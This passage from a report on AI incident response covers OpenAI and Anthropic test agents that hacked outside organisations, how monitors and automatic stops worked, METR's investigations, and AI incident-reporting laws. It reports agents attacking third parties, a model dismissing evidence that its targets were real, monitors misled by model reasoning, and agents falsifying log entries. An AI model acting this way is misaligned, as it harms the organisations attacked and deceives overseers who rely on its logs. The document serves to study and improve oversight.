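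If staff use both time limits in full, an hour could pass before anyone pauses a test. The Decoder reports that the agents carried out about 17,600 actions against Hugging Face in two and a half days, or roughly 300 an hour. An hour is much better than the eight days between the first break-in and the alert of 19 July, but it is slow for a clear breach. OpenAI is working on systems that would end a test automatically if staff did not respond.

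OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. That may be optimistic, because the company improved the monitor's ability to spot this kind of behaviour after studying the incident. The estimate is therefore weaker evidence of how well the monitor would detect a new kind.

Pausing by default also interrupts testing when an alert is false. Suppose a monitor raises 40 severe alerts a month, of which two are real. Staff clear 30 of the 38 false alarms in time to avoid a pause, and the other eight each stop testing for four hours, so the company loses 32 hours of testing a month. The July incident led to a much longer pause at OpenAI. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company had paused its largest planned training run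 of this kind by 18 August and that the run was still on hold on 26 August.

A greater risk may be that tired staff clear alerts too readily to avoid a pause. Anthropic found a similar problem in its training, where reviewers dismissed some valid warnings about flawed tasks as false alarms. Rechecking a sample of cleared alerts, as with dismissed police referrals, would reduce this risk.

### One response plan and a faster stop

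In the technical report's section on centralising incident response, OpenAI promises to add a procedure for misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that conflict with what the developer intended, to its existing AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The procedure has four parts:

- **Triggers.** OpenAI will define which behaviours staff must escalate, such as an attempt to leave a test environment or unauthorised coordination between agents, and how to respond at each severity level.
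- **Escalation.** Reports from employees will follow the same kind of defined route as automated alerts.
- **Teams.** The plan will specify which security, safety and other teams must take part.
- **Decision rights.** It will state who may pause work, isolate systems, arrange for affected parties to be told and approve a restart.

The second part comes closest to fixing the problem in May, when an employee needed a way to get an observation to the security team. The fourth part would make someone clearly responsible for a restart like the one on 7 July. Most of this was still only planned in August, and OpenAI was still reviewing why its earlier response had failed.

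By November, OpenAI could stop its models much faster. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output. The system halts the output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. If the system fails, the models stop too, so a crash cannot leave them running unsupervised. Tracking every job should also prevent a forgotten copy of a model from running for days.

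The 35 seconds start only when someone decides to intervene, and that decision can take up to an hour under the rules from August. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection, and that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. Automatic stops suit a rule this simple, while people can judge ambiguous signs such as an agent's odd reasoning.

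In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, OpenAI reported that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. This pause was longer than the one in July, when testing resumed two days after the alert.

### Anthropic's searches of old test records

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar incidents in its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began the search on 23 July. They stopped all cybersecurity tests the same day, as soon as they found records suggesting that a model had reached the internet. By the next day they had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. Anthropic published its findings on 30 July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs.

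The three incidents involved only six of those runs, about one in 23,500. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran but generally reviewed only a sample of records afterwards. Because the six runs were so rare, a random 10% sample of the records would have had about a 47% chance of including at least one of them, and a 1% sample about a 6% chance.

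The July search also missed an incident. Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the relevant records, and the agent overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff discovered this in August while collecting records for an outside investigator. They searched the missing set and found a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records, including records from training and from many tests unrelated to hacking. It first searched for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million records, about 2% of the total. Claude, Anthropic's model, then reviewed the flagged records. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

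Finding four known incidents again is a weak test. A search that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about one time in 16, and the staff who designed this search knew what those four looked like. A stronger test would hide 60 realistic invented incidents among the records. By the rule of three, a search that found all 60 would probably miss fewer than one in 20 incidents of that kind.

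A model used as a reviewer may also be misled by the reasoning of the model it reviews. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed the company's most serious incident. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors accepted this. Other copies of the same model were much more likely to recognise a real system when they saw the results of individual actions without the earlier reasoning. A search could therefore show the reviewer only the actions and their results at first, and add the reasoning later.

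According to Infosecurity Magazine, outside researchers reported on 4 September that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had made about 18,000 posts on a little-known German wiki. OpenAI confirmed the incident and said that AI developers had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. On 16 September, it disclosed six more incidents.

### How Anthropic's explanation changed

On 30 July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the tests. In Anthropic's view, the models had arguably been reasonable to treat the real systems they found as part of the exercise.

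By 31 August, Anthropic also blamed the models' willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task and their tendency to explain away evidence that the internet was real. On 9 September it confirmed both faults. It wrote that it should not have relied only on what Claude had written to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

To find out whether the models had simply been confused, researchers restarted them from particular points in the records and changed the evidence they saw. The results differed by model.

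| Model | What it did in the incident | What the reruns showed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Kept describing its surroundings as simulated | Stronger hints that they were real made little difference, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised a real company but assumed it was part of the test | It went ahead much less often when given clues that nobody had authorised the attack |
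| Internal research model | Stopped once it realised the target was real | It usually continued, so stopping may have been luck |

The third result undermined one of Anthropic's early reasons for optimism, which was that its newest model was the one that stopped unprompted. Anthropic had noted this in July but cautioned that three incidents were too few to prove a trend.

As with Grok's antisemitic posts, the repair depends on the cause. Closing an open internet connection would be enough if that were the only fault, but a model that also tends to ignore warning signs could cause harm wherever another barrier fails. Anthropic has worked on both problems. Its new software blocks a suspicious action before it takes effect, ends the test and alerts a person. Outside companies that test unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards must now commit to check that the test environment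 is sealed, confirm that each task can be solved and state in the instructions which systems are off limits.

Anthropic found no single root cause in its training, and it has studied the fourth incident in much less depth than the others. Two newer models still took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated repeats of the Mythos 5 incident, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

Anthropic was right to publish its first explanation quickly, because other companies needed to check their own tests. But it could have reported the open connection as a fact and waited until the reruns were finished before drawing conclusions about the models' motives.

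### Telling organisations that had not noticed

Anthropic identified the first three incidents on Friday 24 July and contacted Irregular and the three affected organisations on Monday 27 July. Two of the organisations replied, and neither had detected the activity. Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its account. By 9 September it had notified everyone affected by any of the four incidents.

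These organisations depended entirely on Anthropic to tell them about the incidents. In at least two of the incidents, a model had obtained passwords or other credentials, which remain a risk until the owner changes them, so even a weekend's delay matters. The first message could be short, giving the dates, the accounts and systems involved, any data the model read and a person to phone, with an explanation to follow.

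Notification may have to reach the people whose information was accessed, as well as the organisation that held it. In the fourth incident, according to Infosecurity Magazine, the model read one person's private information. The organisation that held the information may be the only one able to contact that person.

Hugging Face already knew about its break-in, so it asked OpenAI for resources and wider disclosure. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked for $100 million worth of computing resources to help build cyber defences. He also wanted OpenAI to release the details of the attack for others in the industry to study. OpenAI published its technical report a month later.

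### What outside investigators could examine

Both companies brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A developer investigating its own model has an interest in reaching a lenient conclusion, and Anthropic's first explanation had turned out to be too favourable. Anthropic also found the fourth incident while preparing records for METR's review.

The terms of the two investigations differ considerably. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, gives the terms for the OpenAI investigation.

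| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days on site, over three visits | Eight weeks at first, with an option to extend |
| Period covered | 26 June to 13 July, chosen by OpenAI | The incidents, with access to records from outside those dates |
| Access | About 1,300 agent records, more than 70,000 messages and files, and staff who answered questions | Wide access to records, and employees free to share confidential information |
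| Findings | Published on 26 August | Apparently none published by early December |

METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR said that nothing important to its conclusions had been removed, except where the report noted otherwise. It acknowledged that it had considered, while drafting and editing, whether the report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, but it stood by its conclusions.

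METR's remit did not cover OpenAI's investigation, its planned fixes, or the earlier incidents during training. METR therefore did not examine why the warning from May did not reach the right people, and the public has only OpenAI's account of it. According to The Decoder, METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. Such an investigation would need access to internal messages and on-call records as well as the agents' output.

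METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of the log in about 7% of the records it evaluated, so that the log showed a different command from the one they had run. Investigators therefore need a second log that the agent cannot reach, such as a network log. The records were also so long that METR had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which it described as often unreliable.

METR (2026) also reported on 31 August that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. In October, Anthropic gave METR's researchers the same kind of access to its internal systems as employees have (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). Investigators who already have access can start work on the day of an incident, before anyone has decided which records to show them.

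## Laws that set deadlines for reporting AI incidents

Several laws set deadlines for reporting AI incidents, from 24 hours to 15 days, but most apply only to certain companies and to very serious harm. Two of the five duties in the table had no practical effect in December 2026. In September 2026, OpenAI said AI developers had no clear standard for reporting incidents like the ones in its tests.

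| Law | Who reports | Trigger | To whom | Deadline | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | The organisation that decides how to use the data | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk | Data protection authority | 72 hours after becoming aware | Yes, since 2018 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A serious incident | National market surveillance authority, or the EU's AI Office | 2, 10 or 15 days after becoming aware | On paper, but the rules that define high-risk systems start in December 2027 |
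| EU AI Act, Article 55, and code of practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | A serious incident involving the model | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the code | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | Yes |
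| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | The same as in California | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | No, it starts on 1 January 2027 |

None of the four AI-specific duties requires a company to tell the person its system harmed. An organisation's own procedure has to cover that.

### The 72-hour rule for personal data

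The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, is the oldest of the five. It applies when a security breach leads to the loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data. If the risk to people is high, the organisation must tell both them and the authority.

European data protection authorities treat an organisation as aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that personal data has been compromised. The organisation can therefore briefly check a complaint before the 72-hour limit starts, but weekends count towards the limit. The first notification can be incomplete. For example, a company whose chatbot showed one patient's questions to another can report the leak within 72 hours and supply the number of patients affected later. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the limit to 96 hours and requiring reports only for high-risk breaches.

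### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

Some high-risk AI systems are safety components of regulated products, such as lifts. Others serve sensitive purposes that the Act lists, such as recruitment, credit scoring and marking exams. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives the three time limits:

- **2 days** for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement", which is a breach of EU law that harms people's shared interests in several countries
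- **10 days** for a death
- **15 days** for other serious incidents, which include serious harm to health, property or the environment and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights

These deadlines are maximums. The provider must report immediately once it finds a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. If someone has died, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a causal link.

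The time limits run from the day the provider or, "where applicable", the deployer becomes aware of the incident. If an employer learns of a serious incident and takes ten days to tell the provider of its recruitment software, the provider may have only five days left to report it. A contract should therefore require the deployer to tell the provider the same day it learns of an incident.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), serious harm includes a stay in hospital or a psychological illness that prevents normal daily life, even if the AI system causes it indirectly. In one of the draft's examples, an AI system wrongly classes a patient as low risk, so a doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to find. AI regulators will never receive reports of many such errors, however, because if the AI system is a medical device, Article 73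 requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, and medical device law covers injuries.

The Act's definition includes any infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, while the draft would require reports only of infringements that interfere significantly with those rights on a large scale. A recruitment system that excludes women would qualify, but a single unfair rejection probably would not. The Commission says authorities would otherwise receive many reports that require no action.

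A provider may send an incomplete first report and a full one later. Sidhu and colleagues explain that, under the Commission's reporting template, providers give the likely cause early on and the definite root cause in the final report. They also point out that the template includes an "end date" without defining it. This could be the day engineers fixed the system or the day people stopped suffering harm.

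Article 73 also affects containment, because a provider investigating an incident must inform the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. The draft guidance counts software updates, configuration changes and edits to log files as possible alterations. A team that needs to change a dangerous chatbot within the hour should first save the faulty version and send the authority a two-line notice. The Act does not require the team to wait for permission.

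### The delay to the high-risk rules

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of the high-risk rules. The rules for the listed sensitive uses now start on 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products on 2 August 2028. The regulation kept the 2 August 2026 start date for Article 73, which contains the reporting duty. But the postponed rules include the ones that determine which systems are high-risk, so Article 73 does not yet apply to any system. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, reads the law this way in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, which gives the two later dates as the start of the reporting duty.

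Some systems may be exempt from the reporting duty for longer. The Act will apply to a high-risk system on the market before the Act's start date for such systems only if the provider makes significant changes to its design after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private employer could therefore use recruitment software released in 2026 for years without the provider having to report incidents.

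The regulation also changed who receives some reports. If the same company or group built both a high-risk system and the general-purpose model it uses, the provider usually reports to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The same applies to AI built into a very large online platform. However, a start-up that builds recruitment software on another company's model will report to a national authority.

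Providers also lack final guidance. The Act required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025, but the Commission did not publish a draft until 26 September, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). Latvijas Banka still lists the guidance as a draft.

### General-purpose models and the code of practice

A separate duty has applied since August 2025 to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55 requires these providers to track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains.

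Article 55 requires reports "without undue delay" but does not give a number of days. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that many leading developers signed in 2025, sets specific deadlines. It uses the same limits as Article 73 for infrastructure disruption, deaths and other serious harm, and adds a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model's weights. Each period begins when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved.

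Under the code, the first report covers the harm, the chain of events and the response so far, but can leave out the root cause. The developer then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. A developer that has not signed the code must still report incidents under Article 55, but without these fixed deadlines.

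### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. According to the statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, the 15 days run from the discovery of a "critical safety incident". Sidhu and colleagues list the four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
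- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

An incident counts as a catastrophe only if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré et al., 2026) points out that a breach affecting 10,000 users and causing documented psychological harm would not qualify. The paper contrasts this with the EU's rules for banks and other financial firms, which use lower thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients or losses of €100,000.

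The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill describes the 24-hour rule as a duty to inform law enforcement of an imminent threat. The rule covers only critical safety incidents, so it does not require a developer to call the police about a user who describes a planned shooting.

On the state's form, a developer gives the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The form has no question about root cause, and the developer can amend the report after learning more. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains that the reports are exempt from public-records laws and that the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised totals once a year. The office can accept compliance with a federal reporting standard instead.

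New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally had its own definition, based on death or serious injury to at least 100 people or $1 billion in damage. Lawmakers adopted California's definition in 2026 but kept a shorter reporting deadline. From January 2027, a developer that must report the same incident in both states will have to meet New York's 72-hour deadline.

### One incident under all five sets of rules

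Suppose the 14-year-old who got a dangerous diet from the homework chatbot follows it for a month and ends up in hospital with an irregular heartbeat. The homework company built the chatbot on another developer's frontier model. The table shows what each law would require in December 2026 if the girl lived where that law applies.

| Rules | Must anyone report? | Why | What would change the answer |
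|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | No | No breach of security affected her data | Staff email her conversation to another pupil's parents: 72 hours |
| AI Act, Article 73 | No | Helping with homework is not a listed high-risk use, and the high-risk rules have not started | A version launched after 2 December 2027 also grades pupils' work: 15 days |
| AI Act, Article 55, and code | Yes, the model's developer, if the model has systemic risk and contributed to her illness | She has suffered serious harm to her health, so the code allows 15 days | The girl dies: 10 days |
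| SB 53 | No | One illness is far below the threshold for a catastrophe, and nobody lost control of the model | The model also deceived its developer to avoid monitoring, in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe: 15 days |
| RAISE Act | No | The law has not started, and its definition matches California's | The same deception after 1 January 2027: 72 hours |

Only the model's developer has to report this case, and it may never hear about the girl because her teacher wrote to the homework company. The homework company should therefore pass serious cases on to the developer, even though none of these laws requires it to report this one itself. The first row also shows that a careless response can create a reporting duty even when the original harm did not.

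Many harmful outputs trigger no AI-specific duty to report. Rebecca Green's false medical record and the London patient's invented diabetes would not trigger one, because neither patient suffered the kind of serious harm these laws cover. Other laws, such as those on medical devices or child protection, may still apply.

### Near misses

The father prevented any harm by noticing that the pharmacy's chatbot had recommended a double dose, so the case was a near miss. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm. Gomez and colleagues identify SB 53's deception clause as the only trigger in either law that clearly applies without actual harm. New York's amended law copies that clause. The EU code covers some near misses indirectly, because a report on a serious incident should include data on connected near misses. The older GDPR covers more in its own field because its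 reporting duty depends on risk, so a company must report a stolen file of medical records even if nobody has misused it yet.

The best-known argument for reporting near misses comes from aviation. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after making the same mistake. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to pass the warning to other airlines.

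The United States opened a confidential aviation reporting system, run by NASA, in 1976. Pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can generally avoid a penalty. Gomez and colleagues note that international aviation rules also require near misses to be investigated under a no-blame principle.

AI developers can learn from each other's failures in the same way. Anthropic searched its test records only after OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026. If OpenAI had shared what its staff saw in May, Anthropic might have found its own open connection two months sooner.

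Companies could group near misses that share a fault into one report, which would address the objection that reports of near misses would overwhelm regulators. Suppose one fault causes a chatbot to give 1,000 dangerous answers a day, and nobody acts on any of them. If the company reported each answer separately and an official spent 15 minutes on each report, reading them would take about 31 officials working eight-hour days. A single report with a daily count would give the authority nearly as much information. A narrower duty could require a report only when a company finds a new kind of failure.

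Sidhu and colleagues cite the argument that small failures should not be ignored, because some harms look insignificant one at a time but become severe in total. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every serious harm. In their view, regulators could learn from reports of real use where their existing powers are enough and where they need new ones.

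The other objection is that a report could become evidence in a lawsuit. The Commission states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and California exempts its reports from public-records requests. Neither measure necessarily stops an injured person from asking a court to order disclosure. Lawmakers could borrow more from aviation by promising not to penalise a company for an honest mistake that it reports promptly. To protect victims, the promise should not cover injuries or deliberate concealment.

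### Reporting rules in twenty jurisdictions

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and nineteen other economies that host no developer of frontier models. It examines rules in four areas, including serious incident reporting, and records where no rule was found.

Sixteen of the twenty places had at least one provision in three or more of the areas, and eleven had at least one in all four. But only 22% of the provisions were legally binding. Where reporting duties existed, they tended to come from older rules for other industries, so they fell on businesses that use AI, such as online platforms and supervised firms, and seldom on the model's developer. A developer might therefore have to report a dangerous answer in very few of the places where its model gave it.

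### When an incident should cross borders

Gomez and colleagues propose eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response. The assessor first checks whether AI was a cause and whether existing rules exclude the field, as they often do for military uses. Three events then lead to immediate escalation, even if nobody has confirmed any harm:

- A model helps someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
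- A model's weights leak or someone steals them.
- The developer loses control of a model.

The World Health Organization has a similar rule for diseases such as smallpox, which countries must report however few cases they have.

For other incidents, the assessor groups those with the same root cause and rates the harm on a five-level scale. The assessor also considers whether the harm crosses borders, whether it is irreversible and whether a near miss has revealed a fault that other systems may share. The result is a decision to escalate the incident, alert other countries or take no international action.

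Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten cases. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. Grouping mattered most for Grok's sexualised images, which were produced at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. One image might rate only level 2 or 3, while the whole series could reach level 4 or 5. However, the images did not reach level 4 in any single category on the numerical scale, which has no good measure of distress or lost dignity, so escalating them still required judgement.

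The three cases that led to no action included an alleged plot to use the poison ricin and a failure to pass on a credible warning of danger. One country's police may be able to deal with a ricin plot, but if a model had helped the plotters, other governments would want to know which safeguard had failed.

Reporting deadlines are hard to apply to harm that has no clear beginning or end. Gomez and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, which found that fewer than one in 1,000 risked severely weakening the user's ability to think or act independently, though the rate rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Such harm would never trigger a deadline that starts with a separate incident, but it would continually trigger one that starts with any harm.

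One proposal is to copy banks, which expect some fraud every month and raise an alarm when losses exceed a set limit. Developers would first have to agree on categories of harm, because OpenAI and Anthropic currently measure different things. Someone would also have to decide what starting rate of harm is acceptable. If regulators took this year's rate as normal, a chatbot that had always harmed one user in 1,000 would never set off the alarm.

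## What the cases share, where they differ, and the procedure they support

A legal deadline for reporting an incident usually starts when the company learns of it. The company's own procedure determines what happens before then. Four sets of incidents, all large enough to make the news, are a narrow basis for writing such a procedure, so it helps to compare them with larger collections of incidents first.

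### Responses that reach the press

Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, took 9,705 entries from three public collections: the OECD's monitor, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, an independent repository. For each entry, they used only the first news article linked to it. A language model read the articles and listed what people did after each incident. It found no response in 2,803 articles, and a formatting fault lost nine more entries. The model then gave each of the remaining 6,893 entries up to five labels from a list of 32 kinds of response.

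The table shows how common the main kinds were. The ranges reflect differences between the three collections, and one entry can count in several rows.

| Response | Share of classified entries |
|---|---|
| Courts, police or regulators act, or someone sues | 34–45% |
| Someone investigates the incident | 30–43% |
| Someone formally reports or discloses it | 29–42% |
| The organisation restricts or withdraws the system | 20–25% |
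| Someone pays compensation, or a market restricts the product | 13–16% |
| The organisation trains staff or supports the people affected | 11–17% |
| The organisation denies responsibility or refuses to act | 3–4% |

Companies restricted the faulty system in a quarter of these cases, but that share is not a reliable estimate of how often they do so in general, because an engineer's change to a filter is less likely to make news than a lawsuit or fine. Denial is probably more common than the table suggests, because news outlets rarely report on a company that stays silent.

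These figures also cannot show which responses worked. The labels cover promises as well as actions, so xAI's May 2025 promise of constant monitoring would count as a response, although the monitoring did not prevent Grok's antisemitic posts eight weeks later. The first article about an incident also usually appears too early to show whether a repair lasted. Popchanovska and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest linking each response to later outcomes, such as whether the problem returned and how long the harm continued.

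The labels are reliable enough to estimate broad shares but not to describe single incidents. Two people who labelled the same 300 entries chose identical sets of labels for only 27% of them. The model's labels matched one person's on 48% of the entries and the other's on 55%.

In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards (2025) studied 962 incidents from the AI Incident Database. Richards accepts that the database has fallen short of its original aim of preventing repeated failures, as aviation databases do, and argues that it is more useful as a record of who responds after a failure and what the public expects of them.

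### Incidents inside one cloud company

Press reports rarely show how engineers find and stop a fault. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) used Microsoft's internal incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. They found that people, including engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with only 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services. Sidhu and colleagues cite the 38.3% figure from this study.

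The monitors for generative AI were also less accurate. About 11% of their alarms were false, compared with 3.8% for other services. Many of the monitors were adapted from tools built for other kinds of services, and nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview.

Most of these incidents were slowdowns and failed deployments. In a sample of severe ones, 14.5% involved bad output, including 3.8% in which a content filter malfunctioned. Chen and colleagues note that users often identify bad output, so people probably report more than 38.3% of harmful outputs. Staff had to reassign 14.3% of people's reports because they had gone to the wrong team, compared with about 9% of the monitors' reports.

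Engineers often ended an incident without repairing its cause. Code bugs caused 21.5% of the severe incidents, but code changes ended only 7.6%, while rollbacks ended 15.2%. This supports the advice to contain an incident before diagnosing it.

Incidents also ended sooner when engineers had a written troubleshooting guide, which is some of the most direct evidence that written instructions speed up a response. But a company is more likely to have a guide for a familiar fault, and familiar faults are easier to fix anyway. The records come from one company and end in early 2024, so the monitors may have improved since.

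### What companies promise in advance

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) scored the policies that twelve AI developers have published for managing catastrophic risks. One of its 65 criteria was whether the policy describes in detail what the company will do in an incident, including how it will reduce harm and share information.

| Score for escalation procedures | Companies |
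|---|---|
| 75% | NVIDIA |
| 50% | Anthropic, G42, xAI |
| 25% | Amazon, Magic, OpenAI |
| 10% | Meta |
| 0% | Cohere, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Naver |

NVIDIA came first partly because it commits to regular safety drills that test its emergency plans. Ten of the twelve policies scored at least 50% on describing how the company decides whether to release a model, but only four did on escalation.

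The scores are a poor guide to what a company does in practice. Microsoft scored zero, yet its security division has published some of the most detailed advice on AI incidents. xAI scored twice as high as OpenAI but took 16 days to block sexualised edits of real people. The policies deal with catastrophes, so a company with a low score may still have a plan for an output that gives the wrong drug dose. SaferAI, which produced the assessment, also helped write G42's policy.

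Sidhu and colleagues found a similar imbalance in the public policies of eleven developers. Eight clearly offered bug bounties, which reward people for reporting security flaws, but only six clearly described a channel for reporting problems. A company may therefore be better prepared to hear from a security researcher than from a parent whose child received dangerous advice.

### Detection: warnings that led to no decision

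In several of the cases, someone had seen a warning sign well before the company contained the harm.

| Incident | Early sign | Containment | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Testers had doubts before the release on 24 April 2025 | New instructions late on 27 April | At least three days |
| Grok's sexualised images | At least one victim was complaining by 2 January 2026 | Paywall on 8 January, block on 14 January | 6 to 12 days |
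| OpenAI's hacking tests | Staff saw forbidden internet access in late May 2026 | Tests stopped on 20 July | About eight weeks |

The Tumbler Ridge case fits the pattern too. About a dozen employees discussed the account eight months before the attack, but the information did not reach anyone both able and willing to act on it.

Popchanovska and colleagues draw on the engineer Nancy Leveson's model of accidents, which helps explain this. In her model, safety depends on control. Rules and limits pass down from regulators to managers to the people running a system, and information about what is happening passes back up. Accidents happen when a limit is missing or not enforced, or when the information is missing, wrong or late.

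At OpenAI, warnings reached a Slack channel about sycophancy, the support team that replied to Allan Brooks, and on-call staff who explained an alert and moved on, but they did not reach a decision-maker. More monitors would have produced more alerts without fixing this. OpenAI lacked a person with the duty to assess each warning by a deadline and the authority to act on it.

Better monitoring would still have helped in other cases. Anthropic's staff did not know that models had entered other organisations' systems until they searched old records, and OpenAI did not recognise Jesse Van Rootselaar's second account. When OpenAI's monitors detected a rise in content flags from o4-mini, the company withdrew that version within a week.

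Warnings probably get lost less often than these cases suggest. The cases became public through journalists, lawsuits or the companies' own disclosures, and an incident that an employee notices and stops within minutes rarely becomes public.

### Containment: restrictions that were too narrow

Companies tended to restrict the part of a system that had drawn attention and leave similar parts running. Google removed its summaries for two exact searches about liver tests. xAI froze Grok's account on X but left private conversations open. OpenAI repaired the software its agents had taken over, and agents then reached the internet by another route.

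Restricting everything that might share the fault would avoid this, but it would also hurt people who depend on the service. Staff would also become reluctant to report odd answers if every one shut down a whole product. The procedure can limit both problems by restricting more widely when the possible harm is greater. A risk of death or serious injury justifies switching off every version, but clumsy phrasing does not.

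The right measure also depends on what went wrong.

| | Bad update | Misuse by a user | Action by an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is likely to notice | Ordinary users, unless they like or believe the output | Victims and bystanders, or a monitor if the conversation is private | A monitor, or the owner of the affected system |
| What to do first | Save the faulty version, then change its instructions or roll it back | Block the feature or the account, and look for the user's other accounts | Stop every running copy, cut off its network access and cancel exposed passwords |
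| Whom to tell first | People who may act on a bad answer | The person depicted or threatened, and sometimes the police | The owner of the affected system |
| What harm may remain | Some people have already followed the advice | Copies have spread, or the user has moved to another service | Data or passwords are in the wrong hands |
| What to test before reopening | The questions that exposed the fault, on the old version as well | Attempts to get around the block | The same task in a sealed copy of the environment |

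An incident can belong in more than one column. Users asked Grok to undress women, but X had chosen to launch the feature. Closing the accounts of the worst offenders would have left the feature open to everyone else. The person in charge should therefore choose a measure based on what has to stop, and leave blame for the review.

Agents also leave less time to respond. An agent can take hundreds of actions an hour without anyone watching, so an automatic stop is worth some false alarms. An automatic stop would be riskier for a chatbot that people use in a crisis, because it could cut off someone who needs help.

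### Notification: people who had to find out for themselves

Many of the people affected learned of the harm on their own. Rebecca Green read about the mushrooms in her own letter, and victims of Grok's edits came across the pictures online. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models had entered did not know until Anthropic contacted them. OpenAI addressed its accounts of the GPT-4o update to the public, not specifically to the users whom ChatGPT had reassured about stopping their medication.

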